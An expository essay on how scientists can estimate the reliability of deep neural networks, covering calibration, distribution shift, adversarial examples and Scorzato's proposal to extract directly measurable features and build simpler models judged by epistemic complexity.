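# Extracting measurable features from deep neural networks to assess their reliability in science

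## What trained networks compute and how scientists estimate error

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Scientists use these networks to classify medical images, predict the shapes of proteins and search for new materials, often with high accuracy. Scientific predictions normally come with an error estimate, but networks estimate their own error poorly. One proposed remedy is to identify which quantities in the data a network relies on, measure them by ordinary means, and use them to build a simpler model whose errors scientists already know how to analyse.

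### A small classifier

Take a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into 3s and 7s. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel value by a number called a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the offset. If the total is positive the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. That output is the unit's activation. Units in the second layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on. In the notation of Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, the input image is $g^{(0)}(x) = x$ and layer $k$ computes

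$$f^{(k)}(x) = W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)}(x) + b^{(k)}, \qquad g^{(k)}(x) = \max\{0, f^{(k)}(x)\},$$

where $W^{(k)}$ holds the layer's weights, $b^{(k)}$ its offsets and $g^{(k)}$ its activations. The step that replaces negative totals with zero goes by the name ReLU, and networks built on it are very common.

The last layer skips that step and gives one number per class, here $z_3$ and $z_7$. A formula called the softmax then turns the two numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

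$$p_3 = \frac{e^{z_3}}{e^{z_3} + e^{z_7}}, \qquad p_7 = 1 - p_3.$$

The network predicts the class with the larger share, and researchers call that share its confidence. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the correct class receives a larger share across thousands of labelled images.

A feature is a quantity, computed from an input, that a model uses to make its prediction. In logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, a person usually picks the features beforehand. For the digits, they might be the amount of ink in the lower half of the image and the slope of the longest stroke. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. As Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, the features define such a model completely, because the data then determine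 a single best set of coefficients. They also let its user state the domain of applicability, the range of inputs for which the predictions are meant to hold. In a deep network, the features are whatever the layers compute between the pixels and the softmax, without anyone picking them. An activation may track a stroke, a blend of several strokes, or something people have no word for.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, four sources of error

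Scientists traditionally distinguish statistical uncertainty, which is error with a known probability distribution, from systematic uncertainty, which is all other error. Systematic uncertainty includes error from a wrong model or biased data, and even random noise if its distribution is unknown. Scorzato lists four sources of error: the data, the model, any approximation made in applying the model, and the fitting of its free parameters.

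A school experiment contains all four. A student finds the strength of gravity, $g$, by hanging a weight on a string of length $L$, measuring the time $T$ of one full swing, and computing $g = 4\pi^2 L / T^2$.

The first errors come from the data. The student presses the stopwatch slightly early or late, and repeating the measurement shows how much these errors vary and lets the student average most of them away. A ruler that reads 1% too long makes $g$ come out 1% too high every time, and repetition doesn't reveal this. The model adds error because the formula assumes a weightless string and no air. The formula also uses an approximation that holds only for small swings. When released from 20 degrees, the pendulum takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, which lowers the computed $g$ by about 1.5%. Finally, $g$ is fitted to a limited number of noisy timings, so another set of timings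 would give a slightly different value. The model and the approximation produce only systematic errors, while the data and the fitting can produce both systematic and random ones.

The student can address each of these problems by checking the ruler against a second one and using mechanics to correct for wide swings. Every such check relies on further assumptions, but there are few of them, and a physicist can estimate how much error each could introduce.

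The same list applies to the digit classifier. Its data errors include wrong labels, and the approximation step is unnecessary because the network is already in a form that a computer can run. Model and fitting errors remain, but the pendulum has only one fitted number, while a network with a single intermediate layer of 100 units and two outputs has 78,702. None of these has a meaning that scientists could check with a second instrument. Scorzato argues that this difference in scale makes a network's reliability so hard to assess.

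### Why a 99% score is not a 99% chance

The softmax output looks like an error estimate, and for years people quoted it as one. To serve that purpose it would have to be calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain meaning: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual test sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps:

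$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For numerical predictions with error intervals, the counterpart to expected calibration error (ECE) is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. If a laboratory reports 95% intervals but only 70% of them contain the true value, the intervals are too narrow. Calibration and coverage are both averages over a particular set of cases, so a good average doesn't guarantee good results on cases drawn from elsewhere.

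The softmax formula does not by itself produce calibrated probabilities. If the digit network gives $z_3 = 4.6$ and $z_7 = 0$ for some image, the softmax assigns 99% to "3". Halving both numbers lowers this probability to 91%, and doubling them raises it to 99.99%, but the prediction is "3" in all three cases. Applying the same rescaling to every image leaves the network's mistakes unchanged, so its error rate cannot match all three sets of probabilities.

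Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer network classifying small photographs into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.53%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. Their correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by a single number after training. This number, the temperature, is chosen to fit labelled images held back for the purpose. Temperature scaling reduced the same network's calibration error to 1.26%.

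Some newer networks are underconfident and others are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, and found the newer ones underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older, less accurate model. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6%. These patterns did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, studied models that answer questions about medical images and found overconfidence in all three model families tested. Neither larger models nor different prompts removed it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work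 by Kumar and colleagues showing that the binned error tends to understate the true miscalibration. So anyone who wants to know how often a network is right when its score is 99% has to measure this on labelled data from the setting in which the network will run.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The data a model is used on often differs from the data it was trained on. This is called distribution shift, and it is common in hospitals. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it. AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the initial AUCs were measured on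 only 202 images, which the team had also used to pick the best version of each network.

Temperature scaling fitted at the first hospital left the calibration error at the second almost unchanged, but it raised average confidence on wrong answers in all four comparisons, in one of them from 0.721 to 0.764. Confidence rose because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which sharpened every score. Hekler and colleagues saw a worse result under severe image corruption, where recalibrating one model raised its error above that of the original version. Users also cannot count on choosing the right method in advance. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on medical image models and found that the ranking on familiar data only weakly predicted the ranking after a shift.

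Zhang and colleagues also mapped which parts of the images most influenced the predictions. For one network, the influence was concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of a collapsed lung and in all eight confident false alarms. The network had probably learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in the first hospital's patients, although such maps are only suggestive.

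Hein and colleagues proved that as almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, moving it far from the training data, the softmax share of some class approaches 100%. Far enough out, the network behaves as a linear function, so the gap between the class scores grows without limit, and the softmax turns a large gap into near certainty. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, and the result holds at any softmax temperature. It does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, but many scientific measurements have no maximum.

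Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, looked for this behaviour in artificial data made to resemble a scientific measurement, with two classes of points in a plane and true probabilities known exactly. They tested six methods that report their own uncertainty, four of them based on networks. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre, and all six methods were reasonably well calibrated where those points were plentiful. At 700 to 1,000 units, the network methods gave probabilities at or near 1 in almost every case, with a stated uncertainty of about zero. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses no network, gave about 0.5 and a high uncertainty, which is the sensible answer where there are no data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser warn against generalising from three simple datasets. Still, a method's failure to flag such distant points in two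 dimensions is a reason to doubt that it would flag them in data with many more dimensions.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model sums 784 weighted pixels, and someone shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction pushes the sum toward the wrong answer. The sum then moves by 784 times $\epsilon$ times the average size of a weight.

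They demonstrated this on images of the digits 3 and 7. A logistic regression working on raw pixels had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. The shift adds visible speckle, but people can still read the digits easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For colour photographs, a shift no larger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store was enough to change a network's answer. The logistic regression's failure shows that even a simple model is vulnerable when it has hundreds of inputs, because small changes to each one add up. A model with a handful of carefully measured features would have far fewer such changes to add up.

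The main defence is to include altered images in training, but it protects only partially and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four robust ImageNet networks, and the accuracy of the best one falls from 79.7% to 62.3% under attack.

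Researchers tested whether robust networks, which are stable against small changes to their input, place category boundaries where people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed and had 60 people choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but the two rates had to average 50% because every choice matched exactly one network. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Making a network robust evidently does not give it the features that people use.

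### Checked and unchecked uses

These problems don't rule out using networks in much of science. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A chemist may have a network rank a million molecules as possible drugs and then test the top hundred in the laboratory. The laboratory test decides whether a molecule works, so a molecule that the network ranked too high wastes only one test.

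Even here, the tests cover only the molecules the network proposed, so they can't show whether it missed good ones far down the list. Scorzato therefore says that tasks where someone must know how much was missed, such as checking for breaches of regulations, need a real estimate of reliability. Safety systems that act in real time also need one, because they leave no time to check the network's output. So would a hospital that let an X-ray classifier decide which images no doctor looks at. In these uses, people need to know the error rate for the actual patients or machines involved.

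For these unchecked uses, Scorzato suggests treating the trained network as a source of candidate features and building a simpler model on them, provided that scientists can measure each feature directly. If the network must still run to supply the values, the new model keeps all of the network's assumptions, and its errors are no easier to estimate than before.

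## Why reliability may require fewer and clearer assumptions

To estimate how wrong a model might be, scientists compare it with plausible alternatives, so they first have to decide which alternatives to consider. Physicists can do this for a pendulum because they can list the formula's assumptions and ask what happens if each one fails. Scorzato argues that nobody can yet do the same for a deep network, and that better statistics would not solve the problem. He therefore proposes building a simpler model on extracted features.

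### Data alone settle no prediction

Suppose someone wants to know how the digit classifier should label a smudged image that could be a 3 or a 7. They could add the image to the training set as a "3" and train a network that fits every image, or add it as a "7" and train another network that does the same. Both networks are possible because a large enough network can provably approximate practically any function. The two would agree on all the earlier images but disagree about the smudged one.

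However much data scientists collect, infinitely many models fit them, and for any given prediction, some of those models make it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it affects every theory, not only neural networks. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) notes that scientists often face a laboratory version of this problem when they ask whether an instrument was malfunctioning on a particular day. A scientist who answered "yes" whenever it was convenient could protect any theory from any result.

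Successful predictions don't solve the problem either. Scorzato considers a rule that would accept a theory once its successful predictions were improbable enough. The threshold would have to be a probability far below one in ten billion to exclude a crank theory that happened to guess some very unlikely events, but above one in three to admit many theories that scientists accept without dispute. Scientists also can't restrict themselves to tested assumptions, since Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

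### Every error estimate needs a set of rival models

The role of the rivals is easiest to see in the Bayesian method, which many researchers regard as the ideal way to estimate a network's error. Let $D$ be the data, $x$ a new input, $y$ a possible answer and $C$ the class of models under consideration. Then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{M \in C} p(y \mid x, M)\,p(M \mid D), \qquad p(M \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M)\,p(M).$$

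The formula averages the models' predictions, weighting each model $M$ by how well it fits the data and by its prior $p(M)$, its weight before anyone looked at the data. If the predictions differ, the uncertainty is large. But a model outside $C$ contributes nothing to the average, however well it fits. If $C$ contains only networks that classify the smudge as a 3, the formula gives near certainty.

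Researchers must also choose priors. For a fixed model with few parameters, theorems guarantee that the priors' influence fades as data accumulate. This guarantee no longer holds when a model has about as many parameters as data points, or more, as deep networks usually do. Mathematicians have extended it to some larger models, but only by assuming that most parameters are close to zero. In practice, labelled data also accumulate slowly while new models appear quickly, so there may never be enough data to make the priors irrelevant.

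Training several networks and treating their disagreement as the uncertainty takes less computation. Scorzato objects that such an ensemble is informative about error only if the model is right for some parameter values near the fitted ones. Networks with the same design and training data can also share a mistake. If all of them have learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in one hospital's patients, they will agree on the same wrong answers at the next hospital.

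Some researchers train a second network to flag inputs on which the first is likely to fail. Users then depend on the assumptions of two networks instead of one. Scorzato concedes that there is a similar circularity in physics, where physicists use the laws of physics to build the instruments that test those laws. It therefore matters more whether people can list and examine the assumptions involved than whether the method is circular.

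The success rate on held-out test data is a sound estimate for new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, but it isn't evidence that future cases will be drawn that way. Conformal intervals, which use errors on held-out cases to set a range with guaranteed average coverage, need a similar assumption. Test data are also less independent than they look. Researchers have used a few collections, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for so long that knowledge of the test images may have influenced the design of new networks, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. A test score is still useful evidence, but a hospital that uses it to estimate an error rate has to make an assumption about its own future patients.

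### What a network assumes

Scientists tend to agree on which rivals to an established scientific theory belong in $C$, because the assumptions are short enough to read and compare. Scorzato estimates that the assumptions of a typical scientific model take up roughly 10 to 1,000 characters, or 100 to 10,000 including the background theories it relies on.

An equally brief description of a network, such as "this architecture, trained on chest X-rays", would be enough if every network fitting it made the same predictions. Something close to this happens with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore the possible solutions to a problem by taking random steps. Often nobody has proved that the answer will settle down, but practitioners use rules and diagnostic checks to tell when the starting point no longer matters. They can then leave it out of their assumptions.

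Researchers have found no comparably simple rules for deep networks. Until they do, Scorzato argues, a full statement of a network's assumptions has to include either the trained weights or, if shorter, the initial weights and the training data, because these determine its predictions. For the digit classifier, writing out 78,702 numbers to four digits each takes more than 300,000 characters, and many modern networks have billions of parameters.

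The claim that small details matter has good support. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, cites evidence that networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform quite differently, and that conclusions about which design is best often change with the experimental settings. Scorzato also cites adversarial examples, but these are weaker evidence because the logistic regression on raw pixels, which makes few assumptions, was also vulnerable to them.

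Scorzato calls the length of the full statement a model's epistemic complexity. His 2025 paper gives it a formula:

$$\mathcal{C}(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \mathrm{length}\,[P(M')],$$

where $P(M')$ is the list of all the assumptions in a formulation $M'$, and the minimum runs over every equivalent formulation in any language. To be equivalent, a formulation must have the same logical consequences and keep the same quantities measurable with the same precision. Without the condition on measurement, anyone could invent a single symbol for the entire network and declare that it has one assumption. The network's own final score can't serve as that symbol, because an imperceptible change to an image can reverse it.

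The character count for a network is an upper limit, because someone might discover a much shorter formulation that keeps everything measurable. Scorzato says that this would be a significant achievement. The measure has the advantage that it can compare a network with a physical law, whereas the usual penalties on the number of parameters only compare models within one family.

### How simplicity could help

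A model with short assumptions can still be false. Scorzato claims only that short assumptions help indirectly, through interpretability, an agreed set of rivals and scientific progress.

He starts from a common definition of interpretability, the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. In his view, the causes of a model's predictions are its assumptions, so he identifies interpretability with low epistemic complexity. A simulation of the solar system may run through millions of steps that nobody could follow, but it is interpretable in this sense because a few equations determine all of them. Interpretability defined this way doesn't depend on the reader's skill. The definition also clarifies the link to reliability, since people can hardly assess a model if they can't say what it assumes. But it leaves out the reason for a particular result, which patients and doctors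 often want.

The set of rival models matters more for error estimates. Scorzato prefers model A to model B if A is at least as simple and as accurate as B, and clearly better in at least one of these respects. The models that no other model beats are the state of the art. Suppose three models predict the same disease. The first takes 5,000 characters to state and is right 90% of the time, the second takes 500,000 and is right 95% of the time, and the third takes 600,000 and is right 94% of the time. The second beats the third because it is both shorter and more accurate. The first and second are both state of the art, as different compromises between simplicity and accuracy.

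Those survivors form a non-arbitrary class $C$. For networks, this class is very hard to determine, because a network has a huge number of variants of about the same length and accuracy, too many to check. Scorzato concludes that error ranges for complex models must be wider, and that the ranges themselves are less certain.

Scorzato's account of progress comes from *A simple model of scientific progress* (Scorzato, 2016), in which progress occurs when a state-of-the-art model permanently loses that status. When a model with few assumptions fails, there are few things to change, so the failure helps to show what is wrong. Engineers can retrain a network until the failure disappears, but they may not know what else they have changed. Part of our confidence in established theories comes from a long history of corrections that were clear improvements.

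Scorzato defends his rule by showing that it matches choices on which scientists already agree, in fields from gravity to evolution, and he challenges critics to find a counterexample. This is evidence about how scientists choose models, but it doesn't show that error intervals based on the state of the art contain the true value more often than intervals based on a network. Measuring the coverage of both on the same problem would test this more directly, but his argument includes no such measurement.

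Dubova (2025) questions whether simpler models are always preferable. The grammatical theories of Noam Chomsky's school explain human language with a small set of universal rules. Large language models are far more complex, but they produce fluent text and have given scientists insights that those theories did not. Scorzato's rule can accommodate this example because it never trades accuracy for simplicity, so a complex model remains in the state of the art if it does something no simpler model can do.

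### The proposed remedy

Scorzato requires that the network only suggest directly measurable features for another model. This excludes the output of the network's last layer, which nobody can obtain without running the network. Once people can measure the features some other way, the new model no longer needs the network. Scientists can then check the features against what they know from other fields, and the new model may look nothing like a network. Scorzato cites work on "rainbow" networks, which describes trained weights statistically, as progress in this direction.

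He also mentions other approaches. Researchers might discover simple conditions under which a network's predictions are stable, although its flexibility and its sensitivity to detail may be inseparable. They might restrict networks to tasks where the training data can cover nearly every possible input, such as reading printed characters in a few known fonts. Or they might start from idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, whose behaviour mathematicians can calculate exactly.

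### Cross-validation, and cases with no simpler model

In *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a reviewer for the blog of HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, agrees that error analysis needs assumptions. But the reviewer is surprised that Scorzato doesn't discuss cross-validation, the standard way to estimate error in machine learning. Researchers split their data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until every part has been the test set once. They then average the errors, which gives an estimate that can seem to need almost no assumptions.

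The reviewer also points out that cross-validation is valid only if the cases are independent draws from a single source that will also produce the future cases, which users can rarely ensure. For example, ten subsets of one hospital's X-rays all come from the same machines and patient population. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data than a single test set does, but it relies on the same assumption.

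The HLRS reviewer also complains that preferring traditional models whenever possible doesn't tell us what to do when there isn't one, and this is harder to answer. Scorzato explicitly declines to reject networks in such cases, because his rule excludes a model only when a better one exists. A hospital could therefore keep an accurate classifier that has no traditional alternative, but it would still lack the error estimate it needs. Extracting features is a way to build that alternative, but it may fail if the network gets its accuracy from thousands of faint cues that no short list of measurements can replace. The hospital would then have to keep a doctor checking the results, or rely on test scores and state what it assumes about future patients.

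### Trust without looking inside

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't follow that process. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that scientists can still trust the results based on tests of the code and of its fit to reality, agreement between different versions of the simulation, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

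This conflicts with Scorzato's position less than it might seem. He too considers it unreasonable to demand that people follow every internal step. Scientists can also review a simulation's assumptions, even if they can't check its arithmetic, because they write its equations themselves, whereas nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the approach to machine learning and stresses that reliability is more than a track record. Its main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán denies that anyone can justifiably believe that a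 person is a criminal because of their facial traits, however accurate the network is. That seems right, but the reason comes from what we know about faces and crime. To reject the network, we have to identify an assumption behind it and judge it to be bad, which is the kind of review Scorzato asks for.

Reliabilists also set themselves a different task. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the reliability of a computational process gives its users "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, which are reasons that new evidence can overturn. A doctor may have such a reason to act on a classifier's output without knowing whether the classifier misses one in fifty collapsed lungs or one in five.

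Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in trusting networks, but denies that past performance is enough. Rare events may be more common in the world than in the test data, and networks with the same score may differ in ways the test doesn't reveal. We also can't trust networks the way we trust simple instruments. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding the optics, because a lens bends light the same way every time. A network's answer comes from a function it has learned, and no law of nature keeps that function accurate on new inputs. Duede sees more promise in experiments on the networks themselves, although the methods are still immature. Extracting features and testing them would be one such experiment.

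### Black-hole images as a test case

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescopes pick up only part of the signal, so many very different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions such as smoothness. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) conclude in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers could trust an opaque network with this work under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must track any bias their choices introduce. They must also test the network on a domain that other methods have already explored. In a new domain without such a benchmark, the results must agree with those of independent methods.

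In their example of success, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. A network trained on their work flagged 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to understand the network, because people could look at each trail it flagged. But as with the drug candidates, these checks catch false alarms without showing how many trails the network missed.

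Some failures support Scorzato's view that an error estimate holds only within a class of models. Doboszewski and Elder describe a machine-learning model that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. They also discuss PRIMO, an imaging method that was trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes and produced an image about twice as sharp as the standard one. They advise astronomers not to rely on the extra detail, because it comes from the simulations and astronomers can't check it with another method at that resolution. PRIMO doesn't use a deep network, which shows that the source of the assumptions can matter more than the type of algorithm.

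The simulations complicate Scorzato's account of progress because they show that a model built on known equations can fail without it being clear what needs to change. They apply established physics to hot gas around a black hole, but no simulation of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, matches all eleven observations used to test it. Six versions seemed to succeed until astronomers ran them for longer. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault, and so far nobody can tell which. Astronomers can still list these possible causes and vary them one at a time. Such a list is much harder to write for a network that misreads X-rays from a new hospital.

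The premises about data and rival models hold despite all these objections. Doboszewski and Elder themselves require training data that cover the reasonable alternatives. The premise that a network's weights count as assumptions holds for now, but it would fail if researchers found simple rules that made the details irrelevant. Nguyen reports that current theory makes few predictions beyond the settings in which researchers developed it.

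The premise that people must be able to review the assumptions of the very model they use is too strong. Astronomers can reasonably trust an opaque network if they can also study the same problem with an independent method whose assumptions they can review. The case for extracting features is therefore strongest where no such method exists, or where its results would come too late.

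## What makes a quantity measurable

The proposed remedy needs features that people can measure without running the network. How many features qualify depends on the definition of measurement, and a loose enough definition would include the network's own output.

### The network's output as a measurement

Scorzato considers a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. He describes each photograph by a list of coordinates, chosen so that the first one, $\xi_0$, is 0 when the network assigns full confidence to "cat" and 1 when it assigns full confidence to "dog". In these coordinates the entire network reduces to one threshold rule, which predicts "cat" if $\xi_0 < 1/2$ and "dog" otherwise. The coordinates are easy to find, because $\xi_0$ is essentially the output of the last layer. If $\xi_0$ counted as measurable, a network with billions of weights would need fewer assumptions than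 Newton's laws.

But $\xi_0$ records only how the network classifies the animal, which may be wrong. Someone examining the photograph to determine $\xi_0$ could read the colour of each point only to a limited precision, and an adversarial example differs from the original image by less than that. So $\xi_0$ can be close to 0 for one photograph and close to 1 for another that looks identical. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity cannot take opposite values, each with high confidence, on inputs that nobody can tell apart, so he concludes that $\xi_0$ is not measurable.

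A computer reads the pixels exactly and returns the same $\xi_0$ for the same file every time. If this counts as measuring $\xi_0$, the computer is the measuring instrument. Scorzato counts a description of every instrument among a model's assumptions, so the assumptions again include the weights. Repeating a calculation on one file also differs from measuring the same cat twice, because two photographs of the cat almost never have identical pixels.

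How much this matters in practice is less clear, because people usually have to compute an adversarial change deliberately, and ordinary camera noise rarely has the same effect. Scorzato answers that nobody can say how rare adversarial images are without a description of all possible natural images, which nobody has. He adds that researchers have found adversarial examples among natural photographs.

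The obvious short version of a network's assumptions fails because it relies on something nobody can measure. It therefore doesn't support the view, held by some philosophers, that a suitable choice of language can make any set of assumptions trivially short. Scorzato doesn't claim to have proved that every short version of a network must fail. The argument also leaves open whether the earlier layers track something measurable. A network may well respond to the shape of an animal's ears, which people can measure with a ruler.

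Scorzato adapted the argument from an example in classical mechanics in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science* (Scorzato, 2014). A ball rolls without friction on a billiard table shaped like a mushroom. In ordinary positions and momenta, the law of motion takes about 35 characters, plus a few for the shape of the table. Labelling each path with the ball's position and momentum at a starting time shortens the law to "$\xi$ = constant". But the motion is chaotic, so balls that start within a millimetre of each other soon scatter. After a few bounces, a one-millimetre range of the new coordinate corresponds to many separate stretches of the table, each too small for the available instruments to distinguish.

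The theorist could go back to measuring ordinary positions, but would then need a formula for converting them into the new coordinates that gets longer with every bounce. A network presents a similar choice between a short version based on $\xi_0$, which nobody can measure, and a pixel-based version, which needs all the weights.

### One reading, one region

*Science and Illusions* (Scorzato, 2016) requires a valid direct measurement to have the form $P = P_0 \pm \Delta$, with a single central value $P_0$ and a sensitivity $\Delta$ set by the instrument. People can check whether a result has this form without first deciding whether the quantity is measurable. This addresses an apparent circularity, in which a theory's length depends on which quantities are measurable, but the theory itself determines which quantities those are. Scorzato notes that defining one measurable quantity through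 another doesn't solve the problem, because the second quantity must also be measurable.

His 2025 paper extends the condition to several dimensions, requiring that a single direct measurement yield a central value and a convex error region that contains it. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a single scale, a convex region is one unbroken interval.

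A single measurement should give one value with one interval around it. If someone measured the temperature of a room once and reported "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C", readers would suspect a mistake and ask for another measurement. Two measurements at different times of day could produce such a pair of values, and so could a calculation. For example, water is densest at about 4 °C, so a very precise density reading could correspond to a temperature near 0 °C or near 8 °C, but the reading itself is still one value with one interval.

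The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it only partly answers the charge of circularity. Scorzato accepts that he would have to refine it if a theory became simpler by using quantities that meet it but aren't really measurable. The cat-and-dog network shows where the condition is weak. The network's output varies continuously with the pixels, so the values of $\xi_0$ compatible with one imprecise view of a photograph form an unbroken interval. Near an adversarial example, that interval can run from almost 0 to almost 1, so it is convex but tells us almost nothing. A measurement therefore also needs a stated precision that is good enough for its purpose.

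Even if every instrument displayed only 0 or 1, scientists would still have to assume that different people read those symbols in the same way. Scorzato says they can test such assumptions only together with the rest of the theory. A bad choice of measurable quantities may show up later as failed predictions, but no definition can rule it out in advance.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that we can't decide from data alone which patterns to extend into the future. An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before a chosen future date $t_0$, or if it is blue and not observed before $t_0$. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fits the data as well as "all emeralds are green", and it is just as short. But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed after $t_0$ will be blue rather than green.

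In his 2014 paper, Scorzato called grue perfectly measurable. He later distinguished colour and time, which people measure directly, from grue, which they derive from them. Suppose someone finds a plainly green emerald at about $t_0$, but the clock isn't precise enough to show whether $t_0$ has passed. The error region is one box in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and time, because the emerald is either grue and found before $t_0$ or bleen and found after it. A single box around both pieces would also include a blue emerald, which the colour reading has ruled out. A smaller box would imply more precision than the clock provides.

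A grue detector that contains a colour sensor and a clock still calculates grue from colour and time, so it does not measure grue directly. Scorzato argues that a detector without them could match their precision only if there were new physical laws and new directly measurable quantities. The grue theory would become longer, because it would have to include these as well as the old ones, which it would still need to describe objects that stay green.

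The split occurs only around $t_0$, but a more ordinary problem continues long afterwards. If someone finds a green emerald in a drawer with no record of when it was first seen, they can't tell by inspecting it whether it is grue or bleen. An extracted feature would have the same problem if its value depended on something hospitals don't record, such as the software version of an X-ray machine.

Convexity alone can't exclude every implausible theory, because someone can always combine a crude rule about ordinary quantities with a long list of exceptions. Scorzato therefore also counts the length of a theory's assumptions.

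### Direct and derived measurements

Scorzato defines a model as three sets: its assumptions $P$, the results $R$ that follow from them, and a basis $B$ of quantities assumed in the model to be directly measurable, each with a stated precision. The basis needs to include only enough measurable quantities to derive the others.

In the pendulum experiment, the basis contains the length of the string and the time of a swing, and $g$ is a derived quantity. If the student measures $L = 1.000 \pm 0.002$ m and $T = 2.006 \pm 0.010$ s, then $g = 4\pi^2 L/T^2$ is 9.81 m/s², and the extreme values of $L$ and $T$ change it by up to about 0.12 m/s². The choice of basis is largely a convention. A laboratory with a calibrated gravity meter could put $g$ in the basis and derive the length of the string instead. But every derivation must start from quantities people can measure directly.

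A quantity is also measurable only over a limited range. In a simple gas law where pressure is proportional to temperature, both quantities are measurable only where the barometer and thermometer work. If a model's features are measurable, its users can therefore tell when a new case lies outside the range in which anyone has tested the model.

A model's epistemic complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation. Equivalence here covers measurement as well as logic. If a physicist replaced the standard metre with the length of his own foot, every equation would stay the same, but his measurements would become less precise, so the new formulation would not be equivalent. The version of the cat-and-dog network with $\xi_0$ in its basis is also not equivalent to the original, so although it is shorter, it doesn't lower the network's epistemic complexity. No general method can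 find a model's shortest formulation, so people estimate complexity from the shortest one they know.

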